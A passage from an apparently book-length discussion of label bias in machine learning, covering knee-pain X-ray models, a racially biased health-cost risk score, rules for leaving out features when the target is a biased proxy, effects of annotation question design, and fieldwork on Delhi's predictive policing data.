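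$$(Y - \hat{Y})^2 + \lambda \sum_j (C_j - \hat{C}_j)^2$$

where $Y$ is the pain score and $\hat{Y}$ the network's prediction of it. The $C_j$ are the radiologists' grade and 18 other features of the X-ray that they had recorded, and $\lambda$ sets how much these count. The second term pushes the network to notice what radiologists notice. The study therefore didn't discard the radiologists' work, but used it as a hint instead of as the target.

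To see how much of the racial gap each measure of severity could account for, the researchers fitted the equation

$$\text{pain score} = a + g \times \text{Black} + s \times \text{severity}$$

Here $g$ is the gap in pain that remains between Black patients and other patients whose knee damage the measure rates as equally severe. If the extra pain came entirely from damage that the measure picks up, $g$ would be zero.

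| Severity measure held constant | Remaining gap in pain score | Share of the gap accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 | 9% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 | 43% |

The margins of error are wide (3% to 16% for the grade and 33% to 56% for the network), but they don't overlap. The network also accounted for twice as much of the gap between lower-income and other patients as the grade did, and 3.6 times as much of the gap by education. Its predictions were more than a finer-grained version of the grade. When the researchers sorted them into five bins of the same sizes as the five grades, the bins matched the grades for only 49% of knees.

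### Whether the network was reading race

Neural networks can recognise a patient's race from chest X-rays and other scans, as *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023) notes. This is a serious problem for this kind of study, because a network that could identify Black patients might predict more pain for all of them without detecting anything wrong with their knees, and still appear to account for the gap.

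The researchers ran two checks on whether the network was only reading race. First, they predicted pain from the network's output together with race, income and education. Each point of predicted pain went with 0.83 points of reported pain, nearly as much as the 0.94 they found without those three variables. Second, the network predicted pain better than the grade did within every group they looked at, including Black patients. These checks rule out a network that reads only race, but they don't show how much of the 43% comes from reading race.

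Another of their experiments gives a partial answer, although they designed it to test whether the diversity of the training data mattered. They trained one network on data with all the Black patients removed, and five others on sets of the same size from which they had removed randomly chosen non-Black patients instead. The network trained without Black patients reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did, and the networks trained on diverse data reduced it 4.9 times as much as the grade on average.

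A network that has seen no Black patients can't have learned that Black patients report more pain, so its reduction of the gap by about 20% must come from features that are associated with pain in other people's knees too. The further rise to about 44% with diverse training data is harder to interpret. The researchers take it as evidence that diverse data helps, and the networks trained on it may well have learned signs of damage that are more common in Black patients. But they could also have learned to recognize Black patients' knees. A cautious reading is that the X-rays explain at least twice as much of the gap as the grade does, and perhaps nearly five times as much.

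### What the knee study leaves open

The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. That is enough to compare groups, since differences between individuals largely average out, but the network predicts any one patient's pain poorly. The researchers also couldn't tell which features of the knee it was using.

All the data came from a single project, the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which recruited patients at five sites. When the researchers trained the network on four sites and tested it on the fifth, it accounted for 31% of the racial gap on average, and the grade for 7%. This is reassuring, but all five sites followed the same study's procedures. The wider field has the same weakness. A 2026 review, *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, found 33 studies that used neural networks to predict how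 the disease would develop, of which 97% had trained on this dataset and only 27% had tested their models on outside data. One such model, in *Simplifying Knee OA Prognosis* (2025), did worse at an outside site, which its developers attributed partly to a different racial mix of patients.

When the researchers replaced the grade with the network's measure in a simple eligibility rule, the share of Black patients' knees that would be candidates for replacement surgery rose from 11% to 22%. They call this analysis speculative, since they couldn't observe how surgeons decide or whether the extra patients would benefit.

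A pain report is also a human judgement, made by the patient. People differ in how readily they call pain severe, and stress can make the same knee hurt more. These individual differences mostly act as random error, because an X-ray is unlikely to show who exaggerates. But if one group reports more pain than another for the same damage, and the X-ray shows which group a patient belongs to, the network will learn the difference, as the admissions model did with gender.

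### Predicting cost instead of illness

The second study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), examined a commercial risk score. Many American health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complicated needs, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so the systems use a risk score to decide whom to consider. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained one tool's scores at a large academic hospital, along with its inputs, its target and the patients' later records. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

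The tool used a year of insurance claims to predict how much a patient's care would cost the following year. It didn't use race as an input. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered enrolling those above the 55th.

The tool was trained to predict patients' costs, not a human rating of them, and its predictions were accurate. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the predictions against actual costs would have found almost no racial bias. But Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

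Both findings can hold because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers to care, such as transport, jobs, lower trust in doctors and discrimination by doctors. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to reach the same predicted cost, and the more accurately the tool predicted cost, the more closely it reproduced this disparity.

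Diagnoses may have the same fault as costs, though, because people who visit doctors less get fewer diagnoses. Black patients in this sample made fewer outpatient visits. If doctors had missed more of their illnesses, the true gap would be larger than the count of conditions suggests. Laboratory and clinic measurements, which don't depend on diagnosis in the same way, show a gap in the same direction. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and worse diabetes.

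### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of the bias by simulation. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the cutoff for automatic enrolment with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure is widely quoted, but no new model would achieve it, because the simulation used illnesses recorded in the same year that the tool was meant to predict. In a second experiment, closer to what a developer could do, the researchers trained three new models on the same inputs to predict different targets: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black under the total-cost model and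 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. The patients selected by the chronic-conditions model accounted for less spending, which is a small loss for a programme meant to help sick people. Its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

Doctors made the final decisions about who joined the programme, but they did little to correct the scores. Of the people enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have made it 18.3%, while choosing those with the most predicted illness among them would have made it 26.9%. A team therefore can't count on human reviewers to catch a biased target.

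The researchers took their results to the tool's manufacturer. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the tool's bias using data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers to have the tool predict a combination of cost and illness. On one measure, this reduced the bias by more than 80%.

### Features to leave out

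Sometimes a team has only a biased proxy for the true outcome. Arrest records, for example, can't be used to identify people who committed crimes without being arrested. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when a model is trained to predict a biased proxy, adding a feature can improve its predictions of the proxy while worsening its predictions of the true outcome. The usual advice to give a model every available feature, since it can ignore the useless ones, can therefore fail here.

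Suppose two people were each arrested twice last year. One lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood where half of all offences lead to an arrest, and the other lives where a fifth do. The first has probably committed about 4 offences and the second about 10. Suppose also that people's behaviour changes from year to year, so that each person's number of offences moves halfway towards the general average of 6.

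| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Offences last year | 4 | 10 |
| Expected offences next year | 5 | 8 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2.5 | 1.6 |

A model that predicts arrests from past arrests and neighbourhood will correctly rate the first person as more likely to be arrested. If a judge reads that rating as a risk of offending, the two people are ranked in the wrong order. Without the neighbourhood, the model would rate them equally, which is also wrong but less so.

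Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a rule. Let $Y^*$ be the true outcome, $\tilde{Y}$ the proxy, $Z$ the feature in question and $X$ all the other features. The rule is to leave $Z$ out if

$$\text{Cov}(Y^*, Z \mid X) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Cov}(\tilde{Y}, Z \mid X)$$

have opposite signs on average. A covariance is positive when two things tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The condition "given $X$" is essential. In the example, neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour at all, and the negative relationship appears only when we compare people with the same number of arrests. In a simplified model of this situation, where neighbourhood doesn't affect behaviour, the formulas that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive give a covariance of 0.31 with future arrests and −0.06 with future offending.

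The rule assumes that the feature enters the prediction in a straight line, as $f(X) + cZ$ for some constant $c$. In that case, their general result implies that adding $Z$ changes the squared error on the true outcome by

$$c \left[ \text{Cov}(\tilde{Y}, Z \mid X) - 2\,\text{Cov}(Y^*, Z \mid X) \right]$$

with both covariances averaged over $X$. Since $c$ has the same sign as the first covariance, opposite signs always make the error larger. The formula also shows that a feature can do harm when the signs agree. Suppose that a certain neighbourhood adds 3 points to the proxy and only 1 point to the true outcome, on the same scale. With the feature, the model overshoots by 2 points, and without it the model falls short by 1. Leaving the feature out is better whenever its link with the true outcome is less than half as strong as its link with the proxy.

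A team can calculate the covariance with the proxy from its own data, but the other covariance involves the true outcome, which the team doesn't have. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. They had real data on later arrests but had to simulate later offences, under a range of assumptions about neighbourhood and crime. The model without location was better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and record, while the model with location was better if they were sufficiently more likely to. The arrest records couldn't show which assumption was right.

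Outside evidence can sometimes show where police records differ from what people actually did. Research in Seattle used surveys and ethnographic observation to estimate who was delivering drugs, and found that the concentration of police in certain places led to higher arrest rates for Black people than for white people who did the same thing. Another study measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones and compared it with speeding tickets.

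They also applied the idea to a synthetic version of the health-cost data, which protects patients' privacy. Two models predicted cost, one using all 150 available features and the other using only the 128 that described current health, which left out past spending and demographics. However many places the programme had, the smaller model enrolled more Black patients and more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year. This shows that choosing inputs can reduce the damage when a team can't change the target, but it doesn't test the rule for single features, because the researchers removed 22 of them together.

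A team applying the rule still has to decide where to start looking. One practical option is to start from a list of relevant features, as Isley and colleagues did with their 396 admissions measures. When they added the text embeddings back in, the model got better at predicting the corrupted scores and worse at predicting the original ones.

### When a proxy is unbiased

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) sets out the condition a proxy must meet to stand in fairly for the true outcome. The condition depends on whether the proxy is an effect or a cause of that outcome.

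Cost is an effect of illness, and arrest is an effect of crime. A proxy of this kind is unbiased if people with the same true value have the same chances of each proxy value, whatever group $G$ they belong to:

$$\tilde{Y} \perp G \mid Y^*$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". Health-care cost fails, because equally ill Black and white patients cost different amounts.

Other proxies are causes. An employer might use years of schooling as a proxy for skill, since schooling produces skill. The condition then runs the other way:

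$$Y^* \perp G \mid \tilde{Y}$$

People with the same schooling must be equally skilled on average in every group. This fails if one group went to worse schools.

Pain is probably a poor measure of knee damage, because stress or poor treatment can make equally damaged knees hurt more in one group. It is a much better measure of suffering. Whether a proxy is biased therefore depends on what the team wants it to measure, and a hospital deciding who needs surgery may care about both damage and suffering.

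Mhasawade and colleagues mainly ask whether a fairness test run on a proxy gives the right result for the true outcome. The test checks whether people with the same score have the same average outcome in each group. In simulated data on 10,000 people, a model trained on a biased proxy passed the test against that proxy but failed it against the true outcome. Testing against a second, unbiased proxy revealed the failure, but less clearly when that proxy was noisier. A team that checks its target against a poor second measure may therefore miss a real bias.

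They then used the synthetic health-cost data to show how a well-meant correction can backfire. Under their race-blind model, white patients cost slightly more than Black patients with the same score. Adding race to the inputs, the standard remedy, closed this cost gap. But it made the model better at predicting how little would be spent on Black patients, and the gap in chronic conditions grew.

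Adding race can also help. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (2024) describes a disease-risk model in which the faulty data was an input. Family history records were less complete for Black participants, so a race-blind model underestimated their risk. Adding race raised Black participants' share of the half with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. A rule that always includes race, or always excludes it, would be wrong in one of these two cases.

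Applying the causal conditions requires knowledge from outside the dataset. Mhasawade and colleagues' method needs at least one proxy that the team using it already believes is unbiased, and they leave open what to do without one. In the health-cost data, they assume that the number of chronic conditions is such a proxy, although diagnosis also depends on seeing a doctor.

### Questions for choosing a target

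Cost is easy to measure, and *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional evaluation of validity would have approved it as the target for the health-cost tool. A team choosing a target can ask more specific questions.

- Does the decision really depend on this outcome? Health systems wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most, and assumed that these were the ones with the greatest needs. A patient with five well-managed conditions might gain less than someone with two neglected ones.
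- Who has to act before the outcome appears in the records? Knee surgery happens only if a patient sees a doctor and gets a referral. In the 2026 review of knee models, those that predicted surgery were typically the most accurate. Given one patient who later had the outcome and one who didn't, they ranked the pair correctly 87% of the time, compared with 78% for models of physical deterioration. But surgery partly reflects access to care, so part of what they predicted so well may have been access.
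- Does everyone have the outcome? Job performance exists only for people the firm hired, which brings back the problem of selective labels.
- Is there a second measure that comes about in a different way? Blood tests are a useful check on diagnoses. Insurance payments would be a poor check on costs, because the same barriers affect both.
- Would another plausible target select different people? A team can train a model on each candidate and compare who comes out on top. It may not need much data: *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) used a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the health-cost data, to choose the least biased of the three targets.
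- Could the team collect a better outcome for a few hundred people? As Obermeyer points out, hospitals keep X-rays alongside radiologists' readings, but X-rays linked to patients' accounts of their pain are much harder to find. New data costs money, but a sample too small to train a model can still show which features to leave out.

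## Writing the question that scorers answer

Some concepts have no later outcome that a model could predict instead of human judgments. For example, no later event settles whether a forum comment was abusive. A team that wants to score comments for abuse has to ask people, and the labels it gets will depend partly on how it asks.

Survey researchers have known for decades that small changes in a question's wording affect the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking either whether the government should forbid cigarette advertisements on television or whether it should allow them. The two wordings get different results, even though someone who opposes forbidding the advertisements should favour allowing them.

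Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that labelling is open to the same effects as surveys because in both, a person reads a prompt and picks one of a few fixed answers. Labelling may even be more vulnerable, since a scorer answers the same question hundreds of times, while a survey moves on to new topics and then ends.

### How people arrive at an answer

Psychologists divide answering a question into four steps. A scorer who has to say whether a comment is threatening must understand what "threatening" covers, remember anything relevant (perhaps the comment quotes a song), combine this into an opinion, and fit the opinion to the buttons on the screen. Each step can go wrong. If two scorers both find a comment slightly threatening but can only press "yes" or "no", they may press different buttons even though they agree.

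Many people also take shortcuts, which survey researchers call satisficing. Eye-tracking studies show that people don't read every option in a select-all-that-apply list. They tend to skip instructions, and they rarely click on a definition if they think they know the word. Some say "yes" to everything. Others learn that a "yes" brings up more questions and start answering "no". Similarly, if scorers have to write an explanation for every comment they mark abusive, they could learn to mark fewer comments abusive to avoid the extra work.

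Earlier cases affect later ones too. A rude comment can seem mild after ten vile ones. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one scorer who rated how subjective texts were noticed that they gave lower scores after a run of very subjective texts. Eckman and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which scorers became less likely to flag tweets as hateful or offensive as they went on, though its design couldn't separate boredom from other causes. Order effects bias labels when the position of cases in the order is related to a group. For example, if scorers work through a forum's comments one discussion at a time, people who post in the nastiest discussions get the most lenient labels.

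The evidence from labelling is patchier than the evidence from surveys. Eckman and colleagues recommend writing instructions that a 13- or 14-year-old could read, but know of no research on whether this improves labels. Early results on "don't know" buttons are encouraging, though some survey researchers distrust such buttons as an easy way out. One experiment offered the button to half of its scorers; fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall mix of labels didn't change. In another, scorers marked themselves "uncertain" more often on some kinds of text, and the trained model performed worse on the same kinds.

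### Asking about the facts or about the rule

A forum might forbid obscene language and threats. It could ask scorers whether a comment contains either and have a computer apply the rule, or it could show scorers the rule and ask whether the comment breaks it. The two methods should give the same labels. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do, using four invented rules, each broken by any one of three features.

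| Items | Features that break the rule | Extra violations when scorers reported features |
|---|---|---|
| Photos of outfits | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
| Photos of meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Photos of dogs | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance | 15 to 20 points |
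| Online comments | Negative remarks about race, religion and similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

There were 2,000 items for each rule. Twenty people on Mechanical Turk said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a person said "yes" to any of them. Another 20 people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which features were their reasons. The last column shows the average share of people who found a violation in the first group, minus the average share in the second.

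The average gap, regardless of direction, was about 10 percentage points for outfits and comments, and 20 for meals and dogs. Part of that is chance. If half of all scorers would see a violation in a photo, two groups of 20 answering the same question about it would still differ by 12 or 13 points on average. The figures in the table are better evidence because chance differences in opposite directions cancel out over 2,000 items.

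The researchers also tested each item separately. The two groups differed significantly on 3.5% of comments and 37.8% of meals, with the other two rules in between. At the significance level used, luck alone could produce significant differences on up to 5% of items, so the result for comments is weak evidence of a difference on any particular comment. The rate for meals is far higher than luck would produce, and it rose to 63% among meals whose features scorers disagreed about.

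Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether people who saw the rule answered differently because they knew more about the situation, since an outfit can show a lot of skin for an office but not for a party. They asked more people about the features and told them the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. Their answers still differed significantly from those of people who judged the rule. For meals and dogs, mentioning the setting made no significant difference. Asking whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it broke it didn't matter either, nor did asking for the reasons before the verdict.

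The researchers think that scorers give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone, while a mistake about a fact would only describe the world wrongly. That is plausible, but accumulated errors may also have contributed, since someone who reports on three features has three chances to say "yes" by mistake. If each mistake has a 5% chance, a harmless item is labelled a violation about 14% of the time ($1 - 0.95^3 \approx 0.14$). The researchers can partly answer this objection, because people who never saw the rule said "yes" more often to 11 of the 12 features taken one at a time. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the other group gave the features as reasons for a verdict, and a person who has just decided that a meal is acceptable is unlikely to list reasons why it isn't.

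### What the models learned from each question

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained one set of models on the labels built from features and another on the verdicts, and tested both against people's verdicts on new items. The models trained on features were less accurate and flagged more false violations under all four rules. They lost as much accuracy as they would have from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. For comments, switching from features to verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger language model improved it by 2.1%, though these results varied a lot between training runs.

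The test used the verdicts as its standard, so the other models were bound to start at a disadvantage. The experiment shows that the two kinds of label aren't interchangeable, but not that the verdicts were right.

A harsher question can also hurt one group more than another, even if the scorers aren't prejudiced. Suppose a school checks photos of 100 tall girls and 100 short girls. Ten in each group clearly break the dress code, but the same skirts look shorter on tall girls, so 40 tall girls and 20 short ones are borderline. If scorers who report features count half of the borderline cases as violations, they flag 30 tall girls and 20 short ones. If scorers who judge the rule count only a quarter, they flag 20 and 15, so changing the question cuts the gap from 10 girls to 5.

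Balagopalan and colleagues made one preliminary check for an effect like this. The features model flagged more violations than the verdict model, by 13.5 points for comments that mentioned men and 14.6 points for comments that mentioned women. The gap of 1.1 points is small, but it would probably be larger between groups that differ more in how often their cases are borderline.

Asking scorers only for facts may not remove their prejudice, because many of these "facts" are matters of opinion, such as how short a skirt must be to count as short. Asking for them also introduced a new error. The researchers suggest collecting new verdicts under conditions designed to reduce bias, which costs more than reusing old labels.

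### One task on five screens

Kern and colleagues kept the definitions the same and changed only the arrangement of the questions, unlike Balagopalan and colleagues, who changed what they asked. They recruited 917 Americans to say whether tweets from a set of 3,000 contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the task, collected three answers per tweet in every version, and trained BERT, a language model, on each version's labels.

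| Version | Labelled offensive | Labelled hateful | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
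| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

Each accuracy figure is the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it, using test labels from all five versions. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Scorers may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the two boxes together may have made them think harder about the distinction. Kern and colleagues can't tell which, and say they should have included a version with the options reversed. In the last two versions, scorers gave each label less often when it came on their second pass through the tweets, which fatigue could explain.

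Some of these differences carried over to the models. The researchers compared the models' predictions on new tweets using a statistic similar to kappa. For offensive language, the four models trained on split questions scored between 0.86 and 0.90 with one another, but only between 0.68 and 0.75 with the single-screen model.

Eckman and colleagues read this experiment as proof that a finding from survey research improves training data, because splitting the questions produced more labels and better models. Kern and colleagues are more cautious, saying that none of the five versions was clearly superior. Their caution seems right, because four-fifths of the test labels came from split questions, which favours models trained on split questions. The single-screen model was also the worst at predicting offensive labels from its own version. Those labels may therefore contain more random error,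 but this doesn't show that the other labels are less biased.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found the opposite effect on offensive language. Scorers labelled 40.0% of tweets offensive when the questions were on a single screen, and 35.4% or 33.8%, depending on the order, when they were on separate screens. A team therefore can't correct its labels by looking up the effect of a screen design and subtracting it.

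Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same human labels in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*. Across the five versions, the overall rates typically differed from their average by 3.3 percentage points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. When seven AI models labeled the same tweets under 12 designs, the spread was larger, at 5.6 to 5.7 points.

### Telling scorers about dialect or race

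None of these comparisons measured bias against a group of people, but Kern and colleagues drew their tweets from a collection in which an earlier study had found a racial pattern. That study, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English. The higher the estimate, the more often scorers had labelled the tweet offensive (a correlation of 0.42). A model trained on these labels labelled 46% of the inoffensive African American English tweets offensive, compared with 9% of the inoffensive tweets in English typical of white users.

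Some words that are insults from outsiders are friendly or neutral among speakers of the dialect. Scorers who see only the text may miss this, so Sap and colleagues tried telling them. They used 1,351 tweets from two collections and got five answers per tweet from each of three separate groups on Mechanical Turk. The first group of 110 people saw only the tweet. The second, of 143, also saw its likely dialect, and the third, of 81, saw the author's likely race. About three-quarters of the scorers were white. These are the shares of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English:

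| Question | Tweet only | Dialect shown | Race shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this be offensive to anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Is this offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Three of the four drops were statistically significant. The exception was the effect of showing dialect on whether scorers were offended themselves.

However, the prompts also told scorers that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and named examples that are harmless in African American English. So part of the drop may be people following instructions. Sap and colleagues add that scorers may not have wanted to seem prejudiced. They published these rates only for tweets in African American English, so we can't rule out that scorers became more lenient about all tweets. They also didn't train a model on the new labels.

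This approach is the reverse of blind scoring, and which one makes sense depends on why the labels are biased. Hiding the name on an essay helps if a teacher would mark it down because of the name. But if a scorer misreads a greeting as an insult because its meaning depends on who is speaking, hiding the speaker makes things worse. One group can include scorers with each of these problems. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which scorers with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A note about the author's race could give such a scorer another reason to rate the text as toxic.

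Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly with human scorers. The closest recent test is *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026), in which 60 people talked to a chatbot about their own experiences before labelling, while 44 others labelled without this step. Each person rated ten posts that were hostile to some group but contained no slurs and could pass for ordinary opinion. On a scale from 1 to 5, the people who had talked to the chatbot rated the posts' harm at 3.12 on average, compared with 2.78 for the others, and they agreed with one another less.

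Munir and colleagues accept that scorers may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, but take the lower agreement among scorers as evidence against this. That evidence is weak because agreement would also fall if only some scorers did so. In both experiments, the labels moved in the direction the materials hinted at. A conversation about prejudice made people find more harm, and a note about harmless words made them find less.

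### Writing and testing a question

Suppose a firm wants a model to score recorded interviews for telephone helpline jobs. Scorers currently use a form to rate each applicant's communication from 1 to 5. The form doesn't define communication, so each scorer decides what it means, and some will mark applicants down for a foreign accent.

The firm should first write down what it wants to measure. Harvey and colleagues treat labelling as a form of measurement, which starts with an explicit definition before anyone designs the form or collects answers. Here, the firm might want to measure whether a customer would understand the applicant's explanation the first time. It also has to decide whether scorers should report their own reaction or apply a common standard. This choice can matter more than refining the wording. In Sap and colleagues' control group, scorers said a tweet was offensive to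 them in 26.9% of answers, and that it could be offensive to someone in 42.5%.

The question should match the decision. If the score will determine who gets a second interview, the question should tell scorers that and ask whether the applicant should get one under the firm's criteria. Asking scorers to mark their reasons afterwards lets the firm check whether they repeatedly cite applicants' accents. Any definition should be in the question, because scorers won't click on a link. The examples in the instructions should include unusual cases, because people tend to overlook cases unlike the examples they saw.

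Before paying for thousands of labels, the firm can ask a few scorers to think aloud as they work, which survey researchers call cognitive interviewing. A scorer might say, "I had to concentrate because of her accent, so I'd give her a 2." The question has then failed, because the scorer understood everything the speaker said. These interviews can reveal a misunderstanding that all the scorers share, which measuring how often they agree can't do. They are less likely to reveal a prejudice that scorers know to hide.

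In the main round, each scorer should get the recordings in a separate random order, which turns most order effects into random error. This conflicts with methods that choose the next case to label based on what the model has learned so far, like the one Li and colleagues used with census records. Short sessions may limit fatigue. In surveys, prompting people who rush to slow down has worked without making them quit, and the firm could try this too. The firm should be wary of showing scorers an AI model's suggested score, since they may accept it without checking.

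If the firm can't decide between two wordings, it can assign scorers to them at random and compare the results. For bias, the important result is any change in the gap between groups, which takes a lot of data to measure. Suppose the firm collects 2,000 yes-or-no answers, 500 for each combination of wording and group, and about half are "yes". Each of the four rates then has a typical random error of 2.2 points. The change in the gap depends on all four rates, so its typical error is twice as large, about 4.5 points. To reliably detect a 5-point change, meaning one twice the typical error, the firm would need 1,600 answers per combination, or 6,400 in total. For comparison, Balagopalan and colleagues spent about $24,000 on labels for all four of their rules.

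Finally, the firm should keep every individual answer, along with who gave it, under which wording, and at what point in the session. If 8 of 20 scorers would reject an applicant, a file that keeps only the majority verdict records the same "yes" as for an applicant whom nobody would reject. With the individual answers, the firm can later correct for strict scorers, look for drift, or try a different cutoff. Eckman and colleagues also want teams to publish their instructions and screens. They point out that polling companies that have joined a scheme to disclose their methods make more accurate forecasts than others, although careful companies may be more willing to join.

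### Which version is right?

The main objection is that an experiment on wording shows only that wording changes the labels, as Kern and colleagues concede. If each tweet has one correct label, the differences between the labels from their five versions of the screen are errors, and nobody knows which version produces the fewest. If there is no single correct label, the versions may measure slightly different concepts, and a team that picks one may be choosing a concept without noticing. Balagopalan and colleagues also leave open whether it is better to establish the facts first or to reach a verdict and then justify it, as courts and public bodies often do.

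The think-aloud interviews answer part of the objection, because a question that scorers understand is better than one they misunderstand, whatever the true labels are. In some other cases, the intended use of the labels settles the choice. A forum's operators have a reason to prefer verdicts if they want a model to apply the rules as their moderators would, but a team studying how often people swear doesn't have that reason.

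For the rest, the firm needs something outside the labels to compare them with. It could play 200 of the recordings to real customers and test whether they understood the explanation. If ratings under one wording predict the customers' results better, both for applicants with foreign accents and for those without, the firm has evidence that this wording is more valid. Forums have no equally good test for offensiveness. Kern and colleagues suggest using several versions of the screen in the same project, so that the model doesn't depend on the quirks of one. Mixing their five versions would label about 56% of tweets offensive, but the true rate, if there is one, may not be close to that.

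Comparing versions of a question is most useful for finding out whether the wording causes a gap between groups. If applicants with foreign accents score a point lower on one version and only a tenth of a point lower on another, much of the gap on the first comes from its wording. If they score a point lower on every version the firm tries, either their explanations are harder to follow or the scorers share a bias that rewording hasn't removed. Better wording also can't make up for knowledge that the scorers lack. Sap and colleagues could tell people that certain words are harmless in African American English only because somebody already knew how speakers of the dialect use them.

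## Choosing cases and scorers through fieldwork

Finding out how people use a word requires fieldwork, which means collecting data by observation, interviews or surveys among the people and in the places that a score concerns. Its supporters argue that a team has to look for errors where the data originate. In their view, a label records a social situation, such as what a caller told the police and how the call taker interpreted it, but the developer who trains a model on that label usually works elsewhere and sees only the final entry.

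The conclusion is a little too strong, because a team can use name tests, blind rescoring and the Rasch model to find errors without visiting a call centre. But the team has to choose what to test for, and people who have never watched the work may not know what to suspect.

### What people on the spot know

Delhi's police and an institute of India's space agency started developing CMAPS, a system for mapping and predicting crime, in 2015, according to SFLC.in's *Tracing The Rise of Predictive Policing in India*. Vidushi Marda, who works on technology regulation, and Shivangi Narayan, then a doctoral student, studied the police data for a 2020 paper, *Data in New Delhi's Predictive Policing System*. Marda explains in Analytics India Magazine's *In Conversation With Vidushi Marda, Senior Programme Officer at ARTICLE-19* that they had hoped to examine datasets, models and outcomes. After spending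 time with the police, they decided they had to start earlier, with how staff create the data and what those staff take for granted.

In The Polis Project's *Predictive policing and the construction of the criminal*, Narayan describes her fieldwork. The crime maps draw on emergency calls and police station reports. A call taker picks a crime category for each call. Some call takers told Narayan that people in poor areas are always fighting and asking the police to intervene, and that women's complaints of sexual harassment are more about teaching men a lesson. A call taker who believes this might enter an assault as a quarrel. The location database is also weak, so a call from a settlement without standard addresses can appear in the wrong place on the map.

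On screen, each entry has a time, a place and a category, but nothing to show whether the call taker believed the caller.

The fieldwork still doesn't show whether the map overstates or understates crime in poor areas overall. Marda says that call takers take poorer callers less seriously, which would hide crimes in poor areas. Narayan reports that officers closely watch poor residents, such as a boy from a humble background who has a new bike. That scrutiny would bring more of their offences into the records. She and Marda conclude that the statistics overrepresent the poor. That's plausible, but their interviews don't show how many calls staff put in the wrong category. Outsiders can't easily count these errors either, since SFLC.in, a digital-rights group, found almost no public information on how the police check or clean such data.

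Narayan also found a problem that better labels wouldn't fix. When she pointed out to an officer that the recent maps showed no crime in the "Muslim areas" he blamed for it, he answered that the residents went to rich areas to commit their crimes.

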